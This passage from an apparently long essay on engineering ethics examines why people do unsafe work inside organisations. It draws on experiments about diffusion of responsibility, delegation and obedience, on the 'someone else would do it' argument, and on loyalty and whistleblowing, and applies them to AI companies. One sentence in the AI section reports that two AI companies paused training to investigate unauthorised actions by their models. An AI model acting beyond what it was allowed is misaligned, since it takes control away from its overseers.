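Because one taker was enough, nearly all the mice would have died even if people in groups had behaved exactly like those deciding alone. The chance that all eight members of a group would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, which is less than 1 per cent. The rise from 46.0 to 58.6 per cent is better evidence that the group affected people's choices, although the difference is only narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

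A simple model explains the rise. Let c be how much a person minds the deaths of the mice, measured in units of the €10, and let q be the chance that she is pivotal, meaning that the other seven all refuse. If she cares only about consequences, she refuses only if

qc > 1

This is the earlier condition without blame and loyalty, sG > B, with q in place of the felt share s. Suppose an engineer's guilt again has a weight of 10 and her job a value of 6, so she refuses only if q is above 0.6. She sits with seven colleagues, any one of whom could let the danger through, and she thinks each is 90 per cent likely to refuse. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is below 0.6, so she does not refuse. If her colleagues can guess that she won't, they have less reason to refuse too. Falk and colleagues call this moral unravelling.

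Guilt may not have fallen here. In the model, a person suffers c whenever the mice die, even if she refused the money, so c is closer to sorrow about the mice than to guilt about killing them. She minds their deaths just as much as before but expects that refusing the money will save none of them. Someone who felt guilty about her own choice, whatever the others did, would ignore q. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of the participants in groups behaved this way. Among those who were certain they were not pivotal, 17.9 per cent still refused the money.

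The evidence mostly suggests that people did not exaggerate their colleagues' greed to excuse their own. A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer, and 87 spectators with no stake in the outcome estimated how likely a participant was to be pivotal. Their estimates were about the same as the participants', and both were far too high. The participants' true chance of being pivotal was a better excuse than the chance they believed they had, so they did not need to deceive themselves, though they may still have welcomed the excuse.

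The charity experiment repeated the main result more clearly. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish member was enough to cancel a €120 donation, 58.3 per cent kept the money (p = 0.004). When everyone chose a second time, the people deciding alone behaved much as before, but selfish choices in the groups rose by another 12.5 percentage points. The group members had learned that the donation had failed, so they had less hope that refusing the money would help.

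In another version, the eight members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. In the first round, merely belonging to a group did not make people selfish, as 43.3 per cent of those who went first kept the money, which is not significantly more than among people deciding alone. About a third of all members kept the money while nobody had yet cancelled the donation, but about 95 per cent did once they knew that somebody had and the harm was already done. By the second round, however, 76.7 per cent of those who went first kept the money.

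Some engineering work follows the rule in these experiments. If eight teams each build one part of an aircraft's control software and a single careless part can crash it, a team that expects carelessness elsewhere may see little point in its own tests. This reasoning is usually wrong because each additional fault makes a crash more likely, whereas in the experiments a second harmful choice could not make the outcome for the mice any worse.

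Safety approvals often follow the opposite rule: everyone must sign, and one refusal stops the work. If eight people each went along 58.6 per cent of the time, independently, all eight would sign only 1.4 per cent of the time. Nobody could claim that refusing was futile, but each might still leave it to a colleague to object, as bystanders do. The 1.4 per cent figure also assumes that people decide independently, which they don't do in meetings, as the unanimous vote on the Pinto suggests.

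### When one person passes the decision to another

Managers can avoid making a harmful decision by giving it to somebody else. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some players repeatedly divided money between themselves and a recipient, or hired an agent to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Players didn't have to ask for a selfish division, because they could hire an agent who was likely to make one.

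That experiment measured what recipients got, but it does not show why. Each party may have felt less responsible, the player because the agent made the choice and the agent because he was only doing what the player wanted. Or the player may have wanted the money all along and found it more comfortable to take it through an agent.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame directly by letting the victims punish. In each group of four students in Zurich, player A could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. A could also leave the decision to B, who then had to make it. One of the receivers could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

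When A chose the unfair division, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose unfairly, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegation shifted most of the blame to B without reducing the total, which was 5.02 points when A chose and 5.27 when B did.

The receivers knew who had done what and still mostly spared the person who had passed the decision on, so outsiders' ignorance, Shavell's fourth premise, cannot explain their leniency. They did this even when A could only be fair or delegate, which made delegating the less kind option. They were less forgiving when A delegated to a die, taking 2.98 points from him if it produced the unfair outcome. People seem to accept excuses more readily when they can punish somebody else.

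Without punishment, 17 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 56 per cent with punishment. Most of the delegation under punishment was therefore an attempt to avoid disapproval. A players also earned more by delegating, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers never became stricter with delegators.

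Guilt may explain why 17 per cent of players delegated even when they faced no punishment. A player who only wanted as many points as possible had no reason to delegate then, since B might choose the fair division. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some players wanted the unfair division but did not want to be the ones who chose it. Delegating would ease their own conscience as well as give them an excuse to offer other people.

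Delegation did not always lead to worse outcomes, however. When receivers could punish, 61 per cent of groups ended with the fair division if A could delegate, and 63 per cent if he could not. When receivers could not punish, the figures were 20 and 35 per cent. Many B players chose fairly, perhaps because they knew the blame would fall on them. In a firm, a manager who leaves the decision on a doubtful valve to the engineer who designed it may escape most of the blame. But the engineer still has almost as much reason to refuse as if she worked alone, provided that outsiders can see that she decided and that she is free to say no.

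### When someone gives an order

An order takes away, or seems to take away, a person's freedom to choose. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience in the early 1960s and described his results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

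In a variation closer to most office work, someone secretly working for Milgram pressed the switch while the participant did other tasks that the session needed. Of the 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. They could have objected or walked out, but they did not have to hurt anyone themselves. Many engineers are in this position, since they calculate, test or document a product that somebody else decides to sell.

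Milgram also asked participants afterwards to divide the responsibility among themselves, the experimenter and the victim. Those who had obeyed gave themselves about 36 per cent, and those who had refused gave themselves about 48 per cent. This fits the idea that people obey because they feel less responsible, but it fits equally well with people making excuses after the event. Those who obeyed put more responsibility on the victim than the others did, but not more on the experimenter.

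Groups could also strengthen resistance. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. Obedience may also have had less to do with responsibility than Milgram thought. Perry, Brannigan, Wanner and Stam (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used the original records to show that participants who believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey. Some of those who carried on may have suspected that nobody was in pain.

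Later experiments used real shocks, at a level participants had accepted. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen, Cleeremans and Haggard (2016) had pairs of participants take turns pressing keys that could hurt the other person or take money from her. Sometimes the participant chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told her which key to press. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each press, and she estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so psychologists use these estimates to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what follows. Participants gave longer estimates when they followed orders, as if they had felt less in control of the result.

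*Obeying Orders Reduces Vicarious Brain Activation Towards Victims' Pain* (Caspar, Ioumpa, Keysers and Gazzola, 2020) came closer to measuring guilt than studies of people's feeling of control. Participants in a brain scanner felt less responsible for shocks they gave under orders than for shocks they freely chose to give. They also rated the ordered shocks as less painful for the victim, although they knew the strength was the same. A pattern of brain activity that researchers associate with guilt was weaker under orders. This is the most direct evidence that orders reduce guilt itself, and the orders gave participants an excuse without their having to invent one. But inferring an emotion from a brain scan is uncertain, and the experiment does not show that feeling less guilty made people more willing to obey, because it only compared their feelings when ordered and when free.

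The effect may depend on training. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing*, found that people with military experience in low-ranking roles tended to have a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely, while trained officers had a stronger one. The study compared different people at one time, so the army may have selected officers who already felt responsible. If training explains the difference, the way an engineering firm trains junior staff could strengthen or weaken their sense that a decision is theirs.

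### How far the experiments apply to engineers

An engineer who refuses unsafe work risks her salary, which is far more than the ten euros at stake for these participants. The harm she might do, such as a bridge collapse, is also far greater than the death of a mouse. If gains and guilt grew at the same rate, these higher stakes would not change people's choices, but there is no reason to think they do. People can feel only so much guilt, as Kaplow and Shavell assume, while the money at stake has no such limit. The percentages are therefore of little use outside the laboratory. The differences between conditions are more informative, because they show which arrangements weaken restraint.

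The effect is probably weaker among engineers than in the experiments. The students listening to the fit could not talk to each other, and the groups deciding about the mice could not agree to save them. Engineers can ask a colleague whether she has reported a crack. They also have defined jobs, so the person in charge of pressure vessels has little reason to assume that a crack in one is someone else's responsibility. Fischer's meta-analysis found less diffusion of responsibility among people who knew each other.

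Other differences suggest that engineers may be less restrained than the participants were. Participants knew immediately what was at stake, while engineers deal with uncertain risks, and people help less readily when they are unsure whether there is an emergency. Participants chose once or a few times, while engineers work together for years, and behaviour worsened with repetition in both the group experiments and the delegation experiment. An engineer's decision may also affect a friend's bonus, which was not true for anyone in the mouse experiment.

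### How AI companies divide the work

AI development combines all of these arrangements. Suppose a company is preparing a medical chatbot. The data staff collect text from online forums that includes bad advice about doses. The training staff train a model on it. The evaluation staff find that one answer in 500 is dangerous and put this in a long report. The product staff, who have read only the summary, put the chatbot in an app for parents, and a release committee approves it.

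An evaluator who assumes the committee has read the whole report is in much the same position as a student listening to the fit. The committee members decide jointly, and each may think the others would approve anyway. An engineer whose manager tells her to relax a safety filter is acting under orders. When a child is harmed, each of these people can truthfully name several others who could have prevented it.

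For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines for responsible AI ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm, but many of those interviewed did not think they had the responsibility or the power to do this. They tended to see it as a job for people earlier or later in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that people can use without knowing how they work. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their finding, engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

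Engineers use modularity because it makes complicated systems possible, but it also lets them say that their job ends with their component. For some, this is a good excuse. The developer of a general tool for recognising objects in images cannot foresee every use of it. But an engineer who knows that a customer will build the tool into a weapon can say the same thing. Interviews alone cannot show whether this excuse lowered her guilt before she did the work or came to mind when somebody asked.

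Dividing the work also divides what people know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold information, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from interactions between several parts and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. In the last two cases, possibly nobody knew enough to feel guilty. This is a different problem from diffusion of responsibility, and telling staff to take more responsibility would not solve it.

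Outsiders may also struggle to tell who is responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it difficult to trace a failure and every participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when teams and levels of management within a company share responsibility, accountability can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for the harm. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and it lowers both the chance of blame, p, and the felt share, s. An engineer who expects no one to be able to reconstruct the decision has less to fear from other people and also feels less responsible.

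### Does a shared decision divide responsibility?

Feeling less responsible for a shared decision would be reasonable if sharing it really made each person less responsible. One view is that it does, because responsibility is divided among those who take part. But even an equal division would not justify participants in the mouse experiment behaving worse in a group than alone. If five members of a group take the money and eight mice die, each of the five is responsible for 1.6 mice. If all eight take it, each is responsible for one mouse, the same as if she had decided alone. Participants who behaved worse in a group must have had another reason, most likely the thought that refusing would be useless.

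Responsibility need not be divided equally. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each person's share by how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose that receivers expect an unfair allocation with a probability of 45 per cent. A then delegates to B, whom receivers expect to be unfair half the time, so the probability rises to 50 per cent. When B chooses the unfair allocation, it rises to 100 per cent. A caused 5 points of the 55-point rise and B caused 50, so A bears 9 per cent of the responsibility and B bears 91 per cent.

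This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on intentions. It is less convincing as an account of what people deserve. If everyone already expected A to behave badly, his delegating would raise the probability of a bad outcome by less, or not at all, and his share of the responsibility would fall. By this measure, a manager with a reputation for cutting corners would be less responsible for the next accident than a careful manager who did the same thing.

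Others hold that each person can be fully responsible for a shared harm. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person does not become less blameworthy because others took part. If two people together push a third off a cliff, each is fully responsible for the murder. Many legal systems apply a similar rule to compensation, called joint and several liability. The victim can recover the loss only once, but can claim all of it from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then seek contributions from the rest.

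Thompson judges each official by whether she contributed to the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This lets him distinguish the chair of a committee from the clerk who took the minutes. He rejects both the idea that only the person at the top is responsible and the idea that the blame belongs to the organisation as a whole. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests judging companies that supply AI systems in a similar way, by what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

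On this approach, an engineer may be less responsible because nobody told her about the danger or because she had no authority to stop the work, but not merely because many colleagues signed with her. If twelve people on a release committee have all read that one answer in 500 is dangerous, and any of them could delay the release, each has as much reason to object as a sole member would. They can share the work of investigating the fault, but sharing it does not weaken anyone's reason to object.

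## The argument that someone else would do the work

An engineer who decides alone has no committee or manager to point to. She can still say that if she refused, somebody else would do the job. This is the replacement argument, the claim that doing harmful work is excusable because someone else would otherwise do it. It has three steps:

1. If she declines, an equally able person will do the same work.
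2. Her declining therefore changes nothing.
3. An act that changes nothing is not wrong and gives no ground for guilt.

Someone who accepts all three steps has a felt share of zero, even if she did the work entirely by herself.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) describes a scientist who develops chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take his place. Hired killers and torturers could truthfully say the same, but most people would not accept the excuse from them. Glover nevertheless thinks the argument is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

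### Whether refusing changes anything

The first step depends on how many people can do the job. Suppose a project needs ten specialists and only twelve exist. Two refusals make no difference, but a third leaves the project short. If each of the other eleven has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently, the chance that exactly two of them refuse is

55 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.21

The twelfth specialist has about a one in five chance of stopping the project by refusing. If there were a hundred specialists for the same ten posts, her chance would be close to zero. An engineer with a rare skill therefore has a weaker excuse than a junior programmer, although her employer probably pays her more to do the work.

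Glover calls a point like the third refusal an absolute threshold. One more refusal has no effect on either side of it, so an engineer who is sure she is nowhere near it can truthfully say that her choice will not affect the outcome, but engineers are seldom sure. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit lists ignoring very small chances when a great deal is at stake as one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He writes that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million. By the same reasoning, a refusal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a plant that would kill 2,000 people saves two lives on average.

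Even a perfect replacement takes time to find. If a faulty product would injure two people a month and hiring another engineer delays its release by three months, refusing to work on it spares six people, provided that sales do not also end three months later than they otherwise would. During the delay, a test result may come in or a regulator may start investigating.

Refusing can also influence other people. Glover argues that a scientist who takes the weapons job makes such work slightly more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he gets the job, the unsuccessful applicants will probably just complain about the shortage of posts. Turning it down on principle slightly improves the moral climate of his profession and lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".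 This lowers L, what an engineer loses by breaking ranks, for the next engineer, and if she refuses too, it falls again for the one after her. Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing process a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency. Early refusals may then matter far more than they seem to, though nobody can predict when a spiral will begin. An engineer who declines a job offer without giving a reason probably influences nobody.

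Finally, a person who refuses a harmful job may look for useful work instead, whereas the other applicants, who were willing to take it, probably don't choose their jobs by how useful they are.

Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work, let alone useful work. If he refuses the job, nobody will notice and his children will suffer. Glover concedes that in such a case the side effects may favour taking it.

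### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Bernard Williams had described someone much like this in 1973, in a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reproduces. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find a job. His wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the research will go on without George, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue it with more zeal.

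Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, so they seem to have to tell George to accept the job. Williams objected that they treat George's opposition as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh against the salary. Discussing a companion case, he argued that a person's reluctance to do such things expresses the thought that doing them would be wrong. Someone who regards this reluctance as mere discomfort loses touch with his moral convictions, and so loses his integrity.

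Glover replies that moral feelings can be mistaken. An atheist who went to church every week as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt. It may feel exactly like a believer's, so George cannot tell from a feeling alone whether it is a good reason to refuse. Glover also thinks people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean may leave other people worse off. One can admire George's character for refusing and still think he made the wrong choice.

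This dispute is about whether George should feel guilty, which is separate from whether he will. Glover expects that a scientist who took the weapons job for good reasons would still sometimes be disgusted with himself, however often he went over those reasons. If so, someone can take a job because of the replacement argument and still feel guilty.

Parfit's work seems at first to support the argument. He says that an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that somebody else will save the life if you don't. You should save the arm, because the first person will live either way. By the same rule, an engineer whose replacement would do identical work harms nobody.

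But Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither of them made him worse off, given what the other did, yet both acted wrongly, because together they killed him. Parfit calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act and ignore the effects of the set of acts it belongs to.

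This principle probably does not cover replacements. Both gunmen fired, but an engineer who is willing to take over a job has not done anything yet. Parfit defines the group that causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here that group includes the engineer and everyone willing to replace her, because the work would stop only if they all refused. But it is strange to blame the replacements for a product they never worked on. The principle applies more clearly to eight teams who each put a fatal fault into the same aircraft.

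Parfit later withdrew the principle, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that the mistake had been his own. Judged by its actual effects, neither shot was wrong on its own, although the two men together acted wrongly. Whether each man deserves blame depends instead on what he intended and had reason to believe. Parfit compares such people to walkers in a flat valley, where a step towards higher ground does no harm even if it gains no height. If refusing cannot make things worse, and there is even a slight chance that enough others will also refuse, each person should refuse. The comparison fails if refusing would leave someone worse off, as it would George, or if the replacement would do more harm.

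Other philosophers disagree about how much of Parfit's original view can be saved. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes two replies. Frank Jackson denied that consequentialists need to avoid this supposed mistake. Eggleston agreed with Parfit that it is a mistake, but thought this committed Parfit to the view that merely taking part in something can matter morally. George would probably accept that view, because he objects to being one of the people who make chemical weapons, however many weapons there will be.

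Fairness may be another reason to refuse. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip an election, because that doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that this assumes unfairness is bad only when it burdens somebody. Taking unsafe work may burden others anyway. If nine engineers have turned down a well-paid job on principle, a tenth who takes it makes their sacrifice useless and collects the salary they gave up.

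Engineers sometimes argue instead that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return with clearer consciences, and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's similar conclusion about effects too small to notice, but finds his arguments for it highly questionable, including his claim that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. An engineer whose factory slightly pollutes a whole city's air cannot use the bandits' excuse, but she might still say that a replacement would pollute it just as much.

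### When the replacement would be less careful

George's rival would have worked harder on the weapons than George. This leads to a stronger version of the argument, in which the engineer reduces harm by taking the job because the replacement would do more. The stronger version does not need the third step, because it gives the engineer a positive reason to accept. It also contradicts the first step, which assumes that the replacement would do the same work, so an engineer cannot consistently use both versions for the same job.

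Suppose that an engineer would add d units of risk to the public if she took a job. If she declines, the employer finds a replacement with probability q, and he adds r units. Her refusal then changes the risk by

qr − d

| Chance of a replacement (q) | Risk he would add (r) | Risk she would add (d) | Change if she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.10 |
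| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.05 |

In the first row, the replacement is exactly as careful as the engineer, and refusing helps a little because one time in ten nobody takes the job. In the second row, the replacement is 50% more dangerous than she is, so she does more good by accepting. This advantage disappears in the third row, where the employer has more trouble finding anyone else, and in the fourth, where she turns out to be less careful than she expected.

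To estimate these numbers for a real job, she would need to know how often the employer has left such posts empty or dropped a project after people refused, who else had applied, and how carefully they had worked before. Hardest of all, she would need to predict how careful she would be after two years of deadlines, among colleagues she did not want to let down. It would help to know whether anyone in that post had ever managed to stop anything. She would also have to include the effects of delay, of her example to others and of whatever else she might have done.

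Doing a job well does not necessarily make it safer. George would reduce the harm by being a slow chemist, and a brilliant chemist who feels guilty might do more damage than a mediocre one who is enthusiastic. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job and deliberately works as slowly as he can without being sacked. Glover warns that someone who lies all day at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. An engineer who makes a dangerous machine more reliable faces a different problem, because her skill may be the reason it is approved.

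The engineer is also a poor judge of these numbers because she earns a salary if she decides the job is worth taking. She knows her own good intentions but has to guess at her replacement's, and it is tempting to imagine him as reckless, which is close to what Bandura called advantageous comparison. Self-interest did not seem to distort participants' guesses in the group experiments, but they were judging strangers in a simple game and did not have to compare their own conscientiousness with anyone else's. An engineer could guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before taking the job, what she expects to change and what would make her leave, and asking a friend outside the firm to hold her to it.

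### Experiments on the excuse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of markets on moral choices in *Morals and Markets* (2013), using an earlier version of the mouse experiment. As Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reported, 46 per cent of 124 people deciding alone accepted a mouse's death in exchange for €10 or less. Another 72 people traded in a market where one buyer bargained with one seller, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. A third version had many buyers and sellers, and about 76 per cent accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less. In a press release that TherapyToronto reposted, Falk and Szech suggested that the difference may arise because traders share the guilt, see others breaking the same moral norm, and in a large market can tell themselves that if they don't buy or sell, someone else will.

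The excuse that someone else would make the trade may not have mattered much. It should be weaker in a market with one buyer and one seller, where no competitor can take over the deal. But *Markets Tempt* quotes a passage from the paper reporting that 22.2 per cent of traders never traded in the two-person market and 24.1 per cent never traded in the larger one, so adding competitors apparently did not tempt the people who had stayed out.

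The main result is disputed too. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and found the same difference, but noted that people had traded many times in the market and decided only once when alone. Further tests convinced them that repetition, not the market, had weakened people's morals. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, claim that the original results support the opposite conclusion. They also object to calling the bargaining between two people a market, because the buyer and the seller had identical roles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about replacement.

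Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse more directly by comparing what people did when someone else would otherwise take the selfish action with what they did when nobody would. Their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reports that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else would have done so anyway. The version published in 2023 under the same title is more cautious, and describes the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The finding is plausible but not settled.

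If this account is right, the excuse that someone else would do the work should fail where the wrong is obvious, as with a forged test certificate. It should work better for a thinner safety margin, where the engineer's profession may have no clear rule. The excuse would then be most persuasive in cases where guilt is already weak.

### How AI researchers have used the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, gave the best-known recent statement of the argument when he left Google in May 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because bad actors might misuse it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". In an interview with Ben Lazarus of The Spectator, he repeated the excuse but said that he did not really have regrets. He added that, until very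 recently, it had looked as though the benefits would be great.

These are two separate defences. If Hinton had no reason to expect serious harm while he was doing the research, it was not unsafe work as defined here and needs no excuse. The replacement argument matters only for the period when he could see the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, wrote that Hinton is one of the few people who cannot use it, presumably because so few researchers could have done what he did. Even if others would eventually have made the same discoveries, they might have taken years longer, and nobody knows how society would have used the time. Hinton made his remark after the work was done, so it shows how he comforts himself but not whether the thought influenced him in earlier decades.

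AI companies use the stronger version of this argument. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understand the risks but are racing to build very powerful AI first because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Marks said AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

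The case for staying at the frontier of AI is serious. If some company is going to build these systems anyway, the public is safer when the leading companies test them carefully. A careful company can study the most capable models, develop safety methods that others can copy, and show regulators what is practical. If it left, it would lose much of this influence, and its customers might move to a less careful firm.

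However, George's laboratory had only one post to fill, whereas AI companies can all build at once. Suppose a reckless company will build whatever anyone else does, adding 1.5 units of risk, and a careful one would add 1. The total is 2.5 if both build and 1.5 if the careful one stays out. The careful company therefore makes the world safer only if its presence reduces the reckless one's risk by more than 1 unit, for example by taking its customers or persuading it to adopt better safeguards. Its presence could also increase that risk by making the reckless company hurry. The comparison with George is better if the first company to build a very powerful system will largely determine what happens next, because only one company can be first and some company will be.

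A company also has a financial interest in believing that it is the careful one. Nolan reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Several companies may each believe they are more responsible than every rival, but at most one can be right.

The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the work would continue at the same pace without them. Hinton told Lazarus that a pause had no chance because China would carry on if the West stopped. By September 2026, according to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, although both were reportedly also working on more powerful ones. So companies can slow down for a while even with competitors close behind. Whether a longer pause would reduce the danger depends on how many other companies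 joined it, and a company that assumes none would join has little reason to ask.

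## Loyalty and the disapproval of colleagues

An engineer may accept that a product is dangerous, that she is partly responsible for it and that refusing would make a difference, and still keep quiet because of her colleagues. Shavell's third premise is that loyalty inside firms offsets ordinary morality. It can do so through a loyalty norm, a usually unwritten rule that members support the group and do not expose it. Members enforce the rule by disapproving of anyone who breaks it, and they feel guilty if they break it themselves.

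The guilt and disapproval that might stop an engineer from doing unsafe work can also discourage her from reporting it. If she reports a colleague for forging a weld inspection, she may feel that she has betrayed him, and the rest of the team may stop talking to her. So an engineer who keeps quiet out of loyalty may still have an active conscience. She will feel guilty whatever she does, and she may expect to feel less guilty if she says nothing.

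### Loyalty, obedience, conformity and fear

An engineer who knows about the forged inspection might say nothing for several reasons. If her manager told her to drop the matter, she is being obedient. If she has noticed that nobody else objects to such things, she is conforming. She may expect to lose her job if she speaks. She is acting out of loyalty only if she stays silent because she thinks it wrong to get a teammate into trouble.

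These motives often occur together but can conflict. A police officer who lies to his superiors to protect his partner is loyal but disobedient. One way to identify loyalty is to ask whether the engineer would still keep quiet if her manager wanted to know, other teams routinely reported such things, and her job was safe.

*Blind loyalty?* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016) defines loyalty as favouring a group because one believes that doing so is right. A person can be loyal to a group she does not like, or to relatives she has never met. Because loyalty rests on this belief, disloyalty can make people feel guilty, whereas disobeying an order or standing out from a crowd may only make them nervous. So while job protection may help a frightened engineer, it does little for one who feels she would be letting down a friend.

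### Why loyalty has an advantage

In the inequality from earlier sections, L is what an engineer loses by breaking ranks. It has two parts:

L = h + kC

Here h is the guilt she would feel towards her colleagues, C is the weight of their disapproval, and k is the chance that they find out and turn on her. The other side of the inequality is similar, with sG as her guilt about the danger and pD as the blame she expects from outsiders.

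However, several things favour loyalty to colleagues over reporting unsafe work. Many people usually contribute to such work, so an engineer may feel only part of the guilt for it, but if she reports it, she does so alone and feels all the guilt for reporting it. Outsiders seldom learn who approved a valve, while colleagues can often guess who complained about it. She also knows her colleagues personally, and may know the people at risk only as a number in a report.

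In the earlier example of the engineer in a firm, L was 3. Suppose that 2 of this is guilt towards her colleagues and 1 is the coldness she expects from them. Her guilt about the danger would weigh 10 if she were solely responsible, but she feels only a quarter of the responsibility, so it weighs 2.5, slightly more than her guilt towards her colleagues. An anonymous hotline could remove the coldness but not the guilt towards her colleagues, because Shavell's first premise, that people cannot hide what they did from themselves, applies to betraying a friend as much as to endangering a stranger.

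Loyalty complicates the earlier evidence that guilt-prone people behave better at work. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) notes that such people are less willing to act unethically in general, but also favour their own group over outsiders when something draws attention to its interests. Hiring guilt-prone engineers could therefore produce more reports of danger or fewer, depending on whom they feel guilty towards.

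### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Waytz and colleagues ran five studies of how people weigh fairness against loyalty when they decide whether to report someone. In the first, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative for each of seven offences, from taking $1 from a tip jar to stabbing a shopkeeper to death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to report fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.27 for a relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation.

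To test whether the preference affects willingness to report, the psychologists asked 142 other people to write short essays arguing either that it is more important to be just than to be loyal, or the opposite. Those who had defended justice were then more willing to report offences, averaging 4.98 compared with 4.47 for those who had defended loyalty. Most of the difference came from their willingness to report people close to them. For a relative, the averages were 4.44 and 3.56, while for a stranger they were 5.48 and 5.37, which is not a significant difference.

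People who have just written that loyalty matters more than justice may feel obliged to answer consistently. The psychologists therefore repeated the experiment with 151 people who believed the essays and the questions were from separate studies. The difference was smaller (4.67 against 4.30) but still significant.

In another study, 135 people described a time when they had reported someone they knew for doing wrong, or had decided not to. Those who had reported said that fairness had influenced them more than loyalty, by 7.98 to 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had not reported said that loyalty had influenced them more, by 7.55 to 4.51. However, the participants gave their reasons afterwards, and loyalty is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear or apathy.

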